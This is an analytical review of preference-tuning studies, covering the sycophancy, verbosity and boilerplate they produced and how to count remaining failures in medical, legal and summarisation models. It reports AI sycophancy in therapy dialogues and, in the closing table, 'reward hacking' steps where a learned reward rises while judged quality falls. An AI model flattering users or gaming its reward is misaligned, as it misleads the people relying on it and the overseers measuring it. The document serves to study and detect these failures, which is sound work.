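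In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) observed this effect in models that conduct therapy dialogues with autistic children. They wanted to reduce sycophancy, which here means praising a child's wrong answer or following the child off the topic. They first ran SFT on clinical dialogues, then built 912 preference pairs. Language models wrote wrong or evasive replies for the child, and an SFT model responded as the therapist. GPT-4.1 then turned each bad response into a good one, or each good one into a bad one, with as few changes as possible. A specialist removed unsuitable pairs.

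As intended, DPO made the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model less sycophantic. GPT-4.1 judged 86.8% of its responses free of sycophancy, up from 58.2%. But the average response grew from 9.5 to 17.8 tokens, and the rate of repeated four-token sequences rose from 1.0% to 4.1%. The number of responses with 30 or more tokens rose from 4 to 19 out of 182.

To find the cause, the team gave each model a dialogue with a complete reference response and measured the probability that the next token would be the end marker. This probability was substantially lower after DPO than after SFT. When the models continued for 16 tokens, it stayed lower after DPO, and it never rose above one half in more cases than after SFT.

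Lai and colleagues attribute this to the way DPO scores whole responses. The two responses in a pair share much of their wording, and only a few tokens make one of them sycophantic. DPO can make the rejected response less probable by lowering any of its tokens, including harmless ones. Their alternative, TD-DPO, gives the tokens of the rejected response different weights:

$$\log \pi_{\text{weighted}}(y_r \mid x) = \sum_t w_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

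The weight $w_t$ is 2 for tokens that differ from the chosen response and 0.5 for tokens that both responses share. With these weights, 92.3% of responses avoided sycophancy. Responses averaged 7.8 tokens, and only one had 30 or more. The probability of the end marker stayed close to its post-SFT level. DPO and TD-DPO changed the differing tokens by similar amounts, but DPO changed the shared tokens more.

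Differences in length between the training responses may be another cause. The chosen responses averaged 16.3 characters and the rejected ones 12.8, so the model may have learned to write more through DPO, as the Olmo 3 team found with its own data. Training on the same pairs with SimPO, a related method that corrects for length, produced responses averaging only 7.9 tokens. Both causes could have operated together. The measurements show that a weaker end marker accompanies long, repetitive text, but not that the weaker marker causes it.

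### Question formats that trigger the wrong behaviour

The form of a request can also determine whether the output is usable. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chunky Post-Training* that developers assemble post-training data from separate chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour. A model may then associate that behaviour with an accidental feature of the prompts in that chunk.

They traced several cases in Tülu 3, whose training data is public. A language model listed ten features of every training prompt and ten of every response. To trace a faulty answer, the team searched for training responses with the same fault and checked which features their prompts shared.

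One chunk of Tülu 3's training data taught it to extract data. The prompts in that chunk used phrases such as "You will be shown" and "Context:", and called for answers like "YES" or "No". The team rewrote 1,500 logic questions in this style without asking for short answers. Tülu 3 then used 70% fewer tokens, often giving a single word with no reasoning, and its accuracy fell by 14%. A Qwen 2 model with different training data hardly changed. In another case, the exact phrase "Write a Python function" made Tülu 3 leave out its usual introductory sentence. The hospital's model might likewise add or omit the courteous opening depending on how the request is worded.

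In a third case, about 250 training examples corrected questions that assumed false claims about inventions, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane. The model then also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod when a question had the same form. The team confirmed the cause by training new models without the corrections, or with added questions about true inventions. Both changes made the false denials less frequent.

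All these habits came from SFT. Murray and colleagues followed some of them through DPO and the later training with checkable rewards. Neither stage removed them, though some became stronger and others weaker. They also appeared in the 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Tülu 3.

Commercial models have similar faults, but outsiders cannot trace them to training data. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, said the sum was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct result. It also answered no in all 20 trials of "Is 2+5=7?" and every time it was asked "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never when asked "Is it true that 2+5=7?".

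The failures became much rarer but did not disappear when the team added Anthropic's published system prompts, the long instructions that precede a conversation in Anthropic's own products. A company that calls the model from its own software does not get those instructions unless it adds them.

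## Results from medicine, law and unfamiliar domains

A program can detect a missing brace or an answer that never ends. It is harder to judge whether a letter that can be filed correctly would also satisfy a specialist, and the score that rose during tuning may be a poor guide.

### Treatment plans for infertility

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, trained a model to plan infertility treatment, using 8,201 patient records from one hospital in Sichuan, China. Given a patient's age, hormone levels, scans and history, the model made five decisions: the type of infertility, the initial diagnosis, the treatment (11 options), the protocol for stimulating the ovaries (12 options) and the starting dose of the stimulating hormone. It also had to explain its reasoning.

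The team started from OpenBioLLM, an open medical model with 8 billion parameters built on Llama 3, and applied SFT. The records contained the doctors' decisions but no explanations, so a language model wrote those, guided by six examples that two senior doctors had edited. The team then compared the SFT model with three variants:

- For DPO, they took 1,678 cases and marked the recorded decision as the chosen answer and the SFT model's own output as the rejected one.
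- For GRPO, they used the same cases with a hand-written reward.
- For the last variant, they left the SFT model unchanged and added guidelines to its prompt.

No doctor compared two answers to produce any of this training data. The GRPO reward was a weighted sum of matches with the record:

$$r = 0.3\,r_{\text{treatment}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{protocol}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{type}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{dose}}$$

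A dose within 25 units of the recorded one received full credit, and one within 50 units received half credit. The diagnosis and the explanation received no credit.

| Agreement with the record | SFT | Guidelines in prompt | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of infertility | 92.57% | 90.83% | 92.20% | 92.57% |
| Treatment | 73.81% | 74.76% | 75.03% | 76.49% |
| Protocol | 63.70% | 59.44% | 60.90% | 62.36% |
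| Average of these three | 76.69% | 75.01% | 76.04% | 77.14% |
| Diagnosis, at least one match | 87.45% | 87.21% | 41.29% | 89.40% |
| Average dose error (units) | 43.88 | 48.38 | 45.12 | 44.94 |

GRPO had the best average, but only by 0.45 points. Among about 820 test patients, it matched the recorded treatment for 22 more patients than SFT did, but matched the recorded protocol for 11 fewer. It was also slightly worse on dose. Liu and colleagues did not test whether these differences could be due to chance.

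The SFT model's 63.70% accuracy on the protocol overstates how well it chose among the 12 protocols. Its macro F1 score, which weights all 12 equally however rare they are, was only 7.75%. A model that recommended the same protocol to everybody and was right 63.7% of the time would score about 6.5%.

Specialists then reviewed 100 cases, comparing the SFT model's answer, the GRPO model's answer and one based on the doctors' recorded decision without knowing which was which. They picked the SFT answer as best in 51.2% of their choices, the GRPO answer in 26.2% and the recorded decision in 22.7%. They also rated the two models from 1 to 5. SFT scored 4.17 for reasoning against 4.08 for GRPO, and 4.21 for treatment feasibility against 4.09. Both differences were statistically significant but small. The ratings for diagnosis did not differ significantly.

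Liu and colleagues call this reversal an alignment paradox. They suggest that GRPO improved the final answers while the reasoning drifted, because the reward did not cover the reasoning. That is plausible, but they did not test a reward that did. The reward did not cover the diagnosis either, yet the diagnosis matched the record more often after GRPO.

The result may be due as much to the answer key, which is the recorded decisions, as to the reward. The automatic measures count agreement with these decisions, which the specialists liked least of the three. Several protocols can be reasonable for one patient, so a model can match the recorded decisions more closely without giving advice that other doctors prefer. However, it is unclear how much explanation accompanied the recorded decisions, and the specialists may have marked them down for being brief.

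The specialists' preference doesn't measure correctness either, because nobody could check which plan would have led to a pregnancy. They preferred the SFT model even though they found irrelevant or invented information in 18.6% of its answers, compared with 15.0% of the GRPO model's.

The specialists never saw the DPO model's answers, so the study cannot show what they think of preference tuning in the strict sense. On the automatic measures, DPO slightly improved the choice of treatment but cut the share of diagnoses with at least one match by more than half. Liu and colleagues attribute this drop to wording shared by the two long answers in each pair, as the TD-DPO team did for its therapy dialogues. The way Liu and colleagues built the pairs may also have contributed, because in 300 of the 1,678 cases DPO trained the model away from an SFT answer that already had the right treatment and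 protocol.

Higher scores also did not mean better legal quality in the two legal experiments described earlier. DPO gave a summariser of Icelandic rulings its best word-overlap score but its worst legal accuracy, and a model rewarded for citations left most LegalBench questions unanswered.

### A wider margin and almost the same answers

DPO's own training measure can improve a great deal while the model's answers hardly change. In *MedLLM*, Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained a medical model with only 0.1 billion parameters and tested it on multiple-choice questions. They made the preference pairs from exam answer keys rather than human preferences, pairing the right option with each wrong one. They ran SFT and then DPO separately for each exam that had training questions.

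The margin is the log probability of the right option minus that of a wrong one. DPO raised the average margin from 0.10 to 0.54, a factor of 5.2, so the right option went from about 1.1 times as likely as a wrong one to about 1.7 times.

| Test | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | 33.9% | 34.9% |
| MedQA (US licensing exams) | 26.6% | 28.1% |
| MMLU (nine medical subjects) | 29.7% | 32.4% |
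| PubMedQA (questions about a supplied abstract) | 57.9% | 58.2% |
| Average | 37.0% | 38.4% |

Guessing would score 25% on four-option tests such as MedMCQA and MedQA. The paper's text mentions a slight fall on MMLU, but its tables show a rise of 2.7 points. If the text is right, the average gain is at most 0.7 points instead of 1.4.

The average margin can grow without any new correct answers. Suppose a test has two questions with two options each. The right option leads by 1.0 on one question and trails by 0.8 on the other, so the average margin is 0.1 and the model gets one question right. Multiplying both margins by five gives 5.0 and −4.0, which raises the average to 0.5. The model still gets one question right, and its confidence in the wrong answer is much higher.

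Rahman and colleagues conclude that DPO sharpened distinctions the model could already make and added little knowledge. An earlier stage of their training supports this, since the model learned how medical text sounds without learning the facts tested in the exams. As it trained on a large collection of medical web text, its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, fell from 27.3 to 13.6. Over most of that stage, its average score on three of the exams moved only from 29.9% to 30.0%.

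The result may not carry over to the models that companies use, which are many times larger and may hold knowledge that tuning can bring out. Context helped even this small model, which did best on PubMedQA, where each question comes with the abstract that contains the answer. *MedLLM* says in its abstract that the model came within 2.9 points of a 7-billion-parameter medical model on this kind of question, but its results table shows a gap of 14.7 points (58.2% against 72.9%).

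### Kinder answers for carers

*Empathy by Design* (Umucu, Solis and colleagues, 2025) reports better results from DPO. The researchers wanted models to give accurate, simple and sympathetic answers to people who look after relatives with dementia. They tuned three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 1,000 pairs of answers and tested them on 500 other questions.

A language model wrote both answers in each pair. For the chosen answer, the prompt specified simple words, a friendly tone, no prescriptions and about 100 tokens. For the rejected one, it specified complex words, a rude and cold tone, prescriptions and about 200 tokens. The published example of the prompt called for accurate terminology in both answers. The pairs could therefore teach a model to be brief and kind, but they included no deliberate contrast between true and false statements that could teach it to be more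 accurate.

Umucu and colleagues nevertheless report gains in accuracy as well as in tone. These are the scores for two of the models:

| Measure | Llama 3.1, before → after DPO | Mistral, before → after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the reference answer | 0.793 → 0.834 | 0.778 → 0.821 |
| Correctness, judged by a language model | 0.730 → 0.782 | 0.706 → 0.755 |
| Consistency with the reference | 0.801 → 0.844 | 0.793 → 0.874 |
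| Empathy, judged by a language model | 0.696 → 0.725 | 0.707 → 0.756 |
| US school grade needed to read it | 12.7 → 12.0 | 11.9 → 9.3 |

For the similarity score, an embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The score is high when two texts have similar content and wording, but it is a much weaker measure of whether they agree. "Stop the tablets if she feels dizzy" and "Do not stop the tablets if she feels dizzy" can score as close because they share a topic and nearly all their words, even though one of them could do harm. Another team's system also searches by comparing embeddings, and Umucu and colleagues write that its search method struggles with negation and word order.

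A change of style alone could also raise the score. Language models wrote both the reference answers and the training answers. If the references are also short and plain, a model that learns that style will match them more closely even if its facts don't improve.

The consistency score is closer to measuring accuracy. A classifier estimates how far the reference answer supports the model's answer. But an answer with fewer claims is easier to support, so boilerplate such as "Every person with dementia is different, so talk to her doctor" would score well against almost any reference. The correctness score is the best evidence of the three because the judge model scores factual agreement and ignores style. It rose for all three models, by about 0.05 for Llama and Mistral and by 0.20 for the weakest, a DeepSeek model. However, it still measures only agreement with a machine-written reference,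 as judged by another model.

No carer or clinician rated the answers. The study therefore supports only the claim that DPO made these models' answers easier to read and closer to a set of reference answers. The evidence that they became more empathetic comes from a language model's ratings, and the paper reports the gain inconsistently. Llama's empathy score rises from 0.71 to 0.83 in the text but from 0.696 to 0.725 in the table. Umucu and colleagues also report that DPO beat SFT but omit the SFT scores, so readers cannot tell how much the preference pairs added.

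### From Reddit to the news

The preceding studies tested models on the kind of task they had been trained for, but a supplier might tune a model on one hospital department's letters and sell it to another department. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured the effects of a change in domain, though it used everyday text rather than professional documents.

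Their main test was summarisation. They trained models on Reddit posts, with human judgements of which summary was better, and then had them summarise news articles as well. The metric is a win rate against human-written references, with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, as the judge. The gap is the score on Reddit minus the score on news. These are the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

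| Training, on Reddit only | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 44.97 | 15.96 | 29.01 |
| SFT | 59.57 | 36.07 | 23.50 |
| DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 |
| PPO | 44.30 | 59.69 | −15.39 |
| GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 | 3.79 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that DPO over-specialises and that GRPO prevents this. However, the gap between Reddit and news scores, taken alone, makes DPO look much worse than it is. DPO and GRPO score within a point of each other on news, and GRPO has the smaller gap because it gained so little on Reddit. The untuned model already had a gap of 29 points. Part of that may come from the references, since a Reddit user's summary is probably easier to beat than a news site's highlights. PPO has a negative gap mainly because it left the model worse at summarising Reddit posts than SFT alone did.

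A developer who tested only on Reddit would still be misled, because DPO outscored GRPO there by 89.87 to 62.57 but had no lead on news.

The paper is inconsistent about which DPO run these figures describe. According to the text, the model was first trained with SFT on Reddit data. But the main table seems to list the same figures for DPO without SFT, and to give 85.17 on Reddit and 38.29 on news for SFT followed by DPO. If the table is right, GRPO beat SFT followed by DPO by 20 points on news, and the case against DPO is much stronger than the text suggests.

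Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to where the training summaries come from. DPO is an offline method, so every step strengthens whatever separates the preferred Reddit summaries from the rejected ones in a fixed set of pairs, including habits that suit only Reddit. PPO and GRPO are online methods that train on the model's own new summaries, so they do not repeat a fixed set of examples, and the KL penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point. This explanation is reasonable, but the team did not test it, for instance by running DPO on freshly written summaries. DPO also has a term that ties it to the starting model, so the KL penalty cannot fully explain the difference.

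The pattern did not hold for the other model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. With Reddit data alone, DPO's gap was only about 1 point and GRPO's was 8.30. DPO had hardly improved this model on Reddit, where its win rate was about 41%. When the SFT stage also included news articles, DPO reached 87.78 on Reddit with a gap of 20.88, and GRPO reached 72.45 with a gap of 16.58. The size of the gap seems to depend at least partly on how much a method improves the model in the training domain.

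In another test, Karouzos and colleagues trained models on answers from a Reddit forum for engineers and tested them on a forum for cooks. The gaps were close to zero, but the models often answered cooking questions like engineers. When asked whether vegetables under a roasting turkey add flavour, one model explained how they soak up fat and prevent smoke and fires. The judge accepted such answers as helpful. When the team told the judge to mark down answers that did not suit a cooking forum, the win rate of the Llama model after DPO fell from 61.45% to 57.62%. Without knowledge of the new domain, the judge had missed some of the problem.

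The best scores on news came from training on news. The team had a larger model write summaries of news articles and labelled each as better than the original human summary. SFT on these summaries raised Llama's win rate on news to 83.37%, and DPO on the pairs raised it to 78.50%. The same procedure with Reddit posts gave only 44.15% for SFT and 62.88% for DPO, so most of the gain came from the domain rather than the larger model's skill. Training on a tenth of the data worked almost as well.

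Those high win rates deserve some suspicion, because the model was trained to write a language model's summary instead of the human one, and another language model then judged its summaries against the human ones. The outputs also became more alike. About 10% of the summaries followed one template ("The article discusses", "The author argues", "The article also recommends"), compared with about 0.2% of those by humans or by models trained on Reddit. The larger model used the template at nearly the same rate, 10.5%. Each summary reads well by itself, so the win rates don't reflect this repetition.

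### Strong and weak medical specialties

In medicine, a change of domain can be as small as a referral from one department to the next. Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMedBench*, tested 38 models on 2,756 questions that patients and doctors had posted on four medical websites, covering 38 specialties. Each question had at least one reply from a verified physician. A language model turned the physicians' advice into a list of criteria, about six per case, with a weight $w_j$ between −10 and 10. Another language model then checked which criteria an answer met:

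$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{sum of } w_j \text{ over all criteria met}}{\text{sum of all positive } w_j}$$

Results below 0 count as 0. Meeting a criterion with a negative weight, such as recommending antibiotics for a virus, lowers the score.

The best model, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced, scored 39.2%. An answer earns nothing for good advice that the physician on the website did not give, so this score does not mean the model was wrong about 61% of the patients. On 50 cases that two doctors also scored, the automatic scores had a correlation of 0.54 with the doctors' scores, compared with 0.26 when a language model just gave each answer an overall mark.

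Models did better in gastroenterology and emergency medicine and worse in dentistry, paediatric surgery and allergy. Yan and colleagues suggest that common conditions appear more often in training data, but they did not test this explanation. They present the differences in a coloured chart without numbers. The average specialty has only about 70 cases, and the rarer ones have fewer, so some of the differences may be noise. Some fields may also have harder questions than others. A good average over all departments would not show the hospital that the model can write for the lung clinic.

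For each of several leading models, the team had GPT-4.1 classify the cause of failure in the 100 worst cases. The most common cause, at 35% to 48%, was that the model ignored details about the patient or failed to connect them. This category includes template-like answers that overlook a reason not to give a treatment, so it overlaps with boilerplate dominance. Another 22% to 32% of failures came from applying guidelines too rigidly. Invented facts and gaps in knowledge each accounted for 8% or less.

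None of this shows that preference tuning caused the failures, because Yan and colleagues tested finished models and did not compare them with earlier versions.

### Which stage caused the failure

Suppose the hospital's letter mentions the nodule but marks the referral as routine. The model may never have learned that a new nodule in a long-term smoker is urgent. It may have learned this, then lost it during preference tuning because graders favoured calm letters. Or the supplier may have overwritten it by training the tuned model further on old letters. The remedy depends on which of these happened.

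A developer can test whether a model lacks knowledge by supplying it. Yan and colleagues gave six models access to medical references for cases from January 2026. Qwen 3 with 14 billion parameters improved from 8.68% to 15.47%, and GLM-4.5 from 16.19% to 20.45%, but GPT-5.2 improved only from 36.84% to 37.17%. The weaker models seem to have lacked facts that the references contained, while GPT-5.2 either had them already or could not use them. The paper's introduction attributes the failures on new cases to gaps in knowledge, but the results for GPT-5.2, the strongest model, do not fit that explanation. If the hospital's model marks the letter urgent once the prompt includes the relevant guideline, it probably failed before because it lacked that knowledge, and training it on more comparisons between letters would be an indirect way to supply it.

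Some failures in the infertility study came from the tuning stage. For 96 of the test patients, doctors had chosen the standard form of a treatment that injects a sperm directly into each egg. Going by the published rates, the SFT model chose it for 61 of them and the GRPO model for 52, so at least nine of the GRPO model's failures were new, even though it chose the recorded treatment more often overall. Part of that overall gain came from rare treatments, where the numbers are tiny. For example, doctors had chosen one form of genetic testing of embryos for 16 patients, and GRPO chose it for 10 of them and SFT for 7. Doctors had combined two methods for another 16 patients, and SFT matched that choice for one of them and GRPO for none, although the team had added 25 selected cases of this kind to the training.

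Karouzos and colleagues found a clearer case of new failures after training on preference pairs. They trained OLMo 3 on a larger model's safe replies to requests about violence. After SFT, an automatic filter passed 95.64% of its answers to such requests. DPO on pairs made from the same replies lowered the pass rate to 63.14%. Two related methods, KTO and ORPO, did not have this effect on OLMo, nor did DPO on Llama, so preference tuning alone does not explain the drop.

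Further training can make a model worse even without preference data. When Karouzos and colleagues applied SFT to Llama on news and then on Reddit posts, it won 56.40% of comparisons on news. In the opposite order, it won 35.22%. They suggest that the later training on news erased summarising skill the model had learned from Reddit. But SFT on news alone gave 54.90%, so losing that skill cannot fully explain the drop. The invented company figures described earlier also arose when researchers applied SFT to a model that others had already instruction-tuned.

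Suppliers often build on a model that has already been trained several times, so comparing only their own last two versions may not show where a failure began. Liu and colleagues started with OpenBioLLM, a further-trained Llama model, and reported no results for either model before their own SFT. A failure that their SFT and GRPO models share could come from the original Llama, from its medical training or from the hospital's records.

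## Measuring remaining failures apart from the alignment claim

A supplier should report both how much people prefer a tuned model's letters and how many of those letters still fail. Graders, a judge model or a reward model can measure preference. Counting the failures requires an instrument that was not used to train the model or to choose which version to release.

### Keeping the instrument separate

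According to *EvalSafetyGap*, measurements of a proxy and its target (here, graders' preferences and failed letters) must not share test items, a judge, a reward model or a rule for selecting models. If one language model both labels the preference pairs and checks the finished letters, it will tend to overlook the same omissions both times, and the two results will agree because they contain the same error.

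A supplier can understate its model's failures without training on the test if it uses the test to choose which version to release and then publishes that version's result. Suppose ten versions of the hospital's model all fail on 24% of patients. On a test with 1,000 patients, their results will differ by chance, and the best of the ten will show a failure rate of about 22% if the results vary independently. Testing that version on new patients would give about 24%.

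The overlap can also be hard to see. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained open models to reason in Greek. A commercial language model wrote their mathematics training examples and also translated some of the mathematics test questions. The untuned model scored 95.6% on questions translated by people and 90.7% on those translated by machine, but three fine-tuned versions scored 1.1 to 2.8 points higher on the machine translations. A search for copied text had found no mathematics test questions in the training data. Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that the fine-tuned models had adapted to the translator's style of Greek.

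In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) describes the general problem, in which a system is failing but every measurement in use looks as it would if the system were working. The blindness is incidental if someone could detect the failure with the available signals but has not set up the check, and structural if no function of those signals would reveal it. While tuning the letter model, the supplier might watch only the loss, the reward and a benchmark score, all of which can improve as more letters omit the nodule. That blindness is incidental because checking the letters against the available notes would reveal the omission.

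One of Bajaj's cases concerns GRPO code in TRL, a widely used open-source training library. Under one setting, the code used an average over the whole answer instead of a separate ratio for each token, which distorted the KL correction. Loss and reward curves looked normal, and a contributor found the error by comparing the code with a published specification. Bajaj calls this blindness structural because nothing measured during training could have exposed it. But testing the code against the specification would have caught the error before training began, so whether the blindness is structural depends on which checks count as available.

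Bajaj also reports that the monitoring in place missed 53% of 36 publicly documented incidents. This figure can't be used to estimate how often AI systems fail silently, because Bajaj selected the incidents and silent failures are the least likely to become public.

### A before-and-after count

Suppose the supplier prompts both the SFT model and the tuned model to write letters for the same 1,000 patients. A letter fails if it omits a decisive finding or the software cannot file it.

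| | Tuned letter passes | Tuned letter fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT letter passed | 640 | 60 | 700 |
| SFT letter failed | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Total | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |

The failure rate fell from 30% to 24%, but the table gives three more informative figures:

- The persistence rate is 180 out of 300, or 60%. Tuning left most of the old failures in place.
- The new-failure rate is 60 out of 700, or 8.6%. These patients had a usable letter before tuning.
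- New failures make up 60 of the remaining 240, or 25%. Going back to the SFT model would remove these but bring back the 120 that tuning fixed.

The failure rate would fall from 30% to 24% whether a model fixed 60 letters and broke none or fixed all 300 faulty letters and broke 240 others.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, apply this kind of count to nearly 30 combinations of model and training. They call a change from right to wrong forgetting and a change from wrong to right backward transfer. They divide each count by the total number of items, so the hospital's model would have 6% forgetting and 12% backward transfer. They count item by item because remembering one fact does not make up for losing another. Likewise, a better letter about one patient's asthma does not help another patient whose letter now omits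 his nodule.

McNemar's test checks whether fixes outnumber new failures by more than chance would explain. It excludes the 820 patients whose result did not change, because their results are not evidence that either model is better. If the models were equally likely to fail, each of the 180 changes would be as likely to be a fix as a new failure, and a split at least as uneven as 120 to 60 would occur only about once in 100,000 times.

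*Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) gives a formula for the size of the gain and its standard error, with $b$ new failures, $c$ fixes and $n$ cases:

$$\Delta = \frac{c-b}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{(b+c) - (c-b)^2/n}}{n}$$

Here the gain is 6 points, with a 95% interval from 3.4 to 8.6. Treating the two sets of letters as unrelated samples would give a wider interval, from 2.1 to 9.9, because it would ignore the fact that some patients' notes are harder than others for both models.

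The test compares fixes with new failures, so it cannot show that tuning did no harm. With 120 fixes and 120 new failures, it would find no difference, although 120 patients would have lost a usable letter. A supplier that runs the test separately for every department and type of failure also has to correct for the number of tests, since 36 tests at the 5% level produce nearly two false alarms on average. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026), a study of legal questions in Bangladesh, corrected for 36 comparisons.

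### Changes that are not real

Checking errors can produce apparent new failures even when tuning has changed nothing. Suppose the checker catches 90% of bad letters and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones, and the same 300 letters are bad before and after tuning. Of the 700 good letters, about 33 pass the first check and fail the second (95% × 5%). Of the 300 bad letters, 27 do the same (10% × 90%). That makes 60 apparent new failures, as many as in the table, and the same arithmetic gives 60 apparent fixes.

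The supplier could guard against this by having a specialist read both letters for the 180 patients whose result changed. This would take far less time than reading all 2,000 letters, but it would not find failures that the checker missed both times.

Harmon and colleagues deal with a related problem in multiple-choice tests, where a lucky guess before training can turn into an unlucky one afterwards. They estimate how much apparent forgetting comes from guessing and subtract it. With $k$ options and accuracies $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$, the estimate is

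$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}})$$

The fraction is the share of questions answered correctly by luck before training, and the other factor is the share answered wrongly afterwards. If accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, the formula gives 2%, so forgetting of 10% becomes 8%. (The paper's own example gives about 6%, which does not follow from its formula.)

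Most models also choose their words partly at random, so the quality of a model's letters can vary between runs on the same notes. Running the SFT model twice on those notes shows how many changes occur without further training. Only changes beyond that number are evidence about tuning.

### What the win rate would show

A win rate barely reflects any of this, even when graders are careful. Suppose they choose the tuned letter 95% of the time when tuning fixed the letter, 20% of the time when tuning broke it, and, because the tuned letter reads better, 75% of the time otherwise. The tuned model would win 74.1% of the comparisons. A model that fixed 60 letters and broke none would win 76.2%. With 1,000 comparisons, each figure has a margin of error of about 2.7 points, so a developer could not tell the two models apart.

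A failure count, unlike a win rate, can also be compared with a limit. Bajaj proposes at most one failure per 1,000 requests for uses such as medical triage and 20 per 1,000 for internal tools, and counts each critical failure as three. These limits are one author's proposal, but checking any limit that low requires a large test. If 1,000 letters contain no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 letters without a failure.

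### Measures of boilerplate and format

The failure count depends on a definition of failure that someone can apply to every letter. Boilerplate and format need separate measures, and a bad letter can pass both.

| Measure | What to compute | How a bad letter can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Case facts used | Share of the decisive findings, as listed by a specialist, that the letter states correctly | It copies out all four pages of notes |
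| Shared phrases | Share of the letter's five-word sequences that also appear in letters about unrelated conditions | It rewords the same empty sentences |
| Patient matching | Share of letters that a reader can match to the right notes among those of similar patients | It gives the patient's age and job but omits the nodule |
| Parse rate | Share of outputs that the software can read | Every field is empty |
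| Schema validity | Share of outputs with all the required fields, each of a permitted type | The findings field contains "See notes" |
| Correctness | Share of correct outputs, out of all outputs and out of valid ones | The model leaves hard cases unanswered, which raises the second figure |

The list of decisive findings has to come from the notes before anyone reads the letters, or the letters will influence what seems decisive. Yan and colleagues' medical benchmark, described earlier, works in a similar way. A separate count of unsupported statements catches a model that adds guessed findings, some of which may happen to be right.

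Before measuring shared phrases, the supplier should remove approved standard wording such as the confidentiality notice. Li and Liu measured shared phrases by searching summaries of unrelated companies for the same invented amounts. This worked well because the amounts recurred word for word. It would work less well for courteous sentences, which can be worded in many ways.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, automated the matching test. They used reinforcement learning to train language models for tasks of several steps, such as planning and web navigation, and examined the reasoning that the models wrote before each action. Developers often monitor such training through entropy, a measure of how varied the text is. Entropy has two parts:

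$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

$X$ is the input and $Z$ is the model's reasoning. $H(Z \mid X)$ measures how much the reasoning varies for the same input, and $I(X;Z)$, the mutual information, measures how much we can infer from the reasoning about which input it came from. If a model draws on the same twenty versions of a paragraph for every patient, its reasoning varies a lot for each patient, but the mutual information is zero. Wang and colleagues call this template collapse, and the entropy measures in common use do not detect it.

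To estimate the mutual information, they take reasoning texts written for $P$ different inputs and calculate the probability of each text given each input. Retrieval accuracy is the share of texts that are most probable given their own input. If the texts are interchangeable, it falls to $1/P$, or 1.56% for 64 inputs. Their main measure of mutual information correlated only moderately with final task performance (0.39), but the correlations for the entropy measures had the wrong sign (−0.11 to −0.14).

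A patient's name can identify the right notes without any medical content, so before applying the method to letters, the supplier should remove names and numbers. It should also compare patients with the same complaint. Wang and colleagues get the probabilities from the model being trained, which takes little extra compute, but a comparison of letters from before and after tuning should use one fixed model for both. They also define a per-token score, the log probability per token given the right input minus the log probability per token given a random mixture of all the inputs. With $P$ inputs, this score cannot exceed $\log P$ divided by the length of the text. If tuning doubled the length of perfectly identifiable letters, their score would halve but their retrieval accuracy would not change.

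### Which outputs to include

Researchers who measure format have to decide how to treat outputs that the program cannot read. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) gives an example from ordinary fine-tuning. On one dataset of 750 claims, the untuned model gave no readable verdict on 281, while the fine-tuned model gave one on all 750. When only readable verdicts were counted, the fine-tuned model looked 2.11 points worse, but its score covered all 750 claims and the untuned model's covered only 469. On those 469 claims, the difference was 1.07 points and could easily have been due to chance.

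Accuracy over all outputs is closer to what the hospital needs, since it can't use an unreadable letter. Accuracy over valid outputs helps locate the fault. In Sahoo and Shenk's legal experiment, accuracy collapsed over all outputs but not over valid ones, which pointed to the missing answer line. A fair comparison of two models' accuracy over valid outputs uses only cases that both models answered.

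One format measure can improve while another gets worse. In *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?*, fine-tuning a model with 4 billion parameters reduced unreadable answers to Bangla exam questions from 7.6% to 2.3%, but the share of outputs containing a block of reasoning that should have been hidden rose from zero to 33.1%. In English, fine-tuning a 2-billion-parameter version reduced unreadable answers from 16.7% to 0.8%, while leaked reasoning rose from 0% to 30.7%. The parser could evidently still extract answers despite the extra text, but software that displays the whole output would show that text to a client.

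### Whether the reward and the judges move together

A before-and-after count compares two versions of a model. With versions saved during training, a developer can also look for the point where the reward kept rising but the answers stopped improving. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) classifies each step from one saved version to the next by whether the learned reward and an outside judge's score rose or fell for the same prompt. The last column gives the counts for PPO without a KL penalty, the most aggressive training in the study.

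| Reward | Judge's score | Name in the study | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Stable alignment | 26 |
| Rises | Falls | Reward hacking | 37 |
| Falls | Falls | Optimisation collapse | 27 |
| Falls | Rises | Proxy under-alignment | 30 |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Conservative stagnation | 10 |
| Only one of the two changes | | Mixed or ambiguous | 126 |

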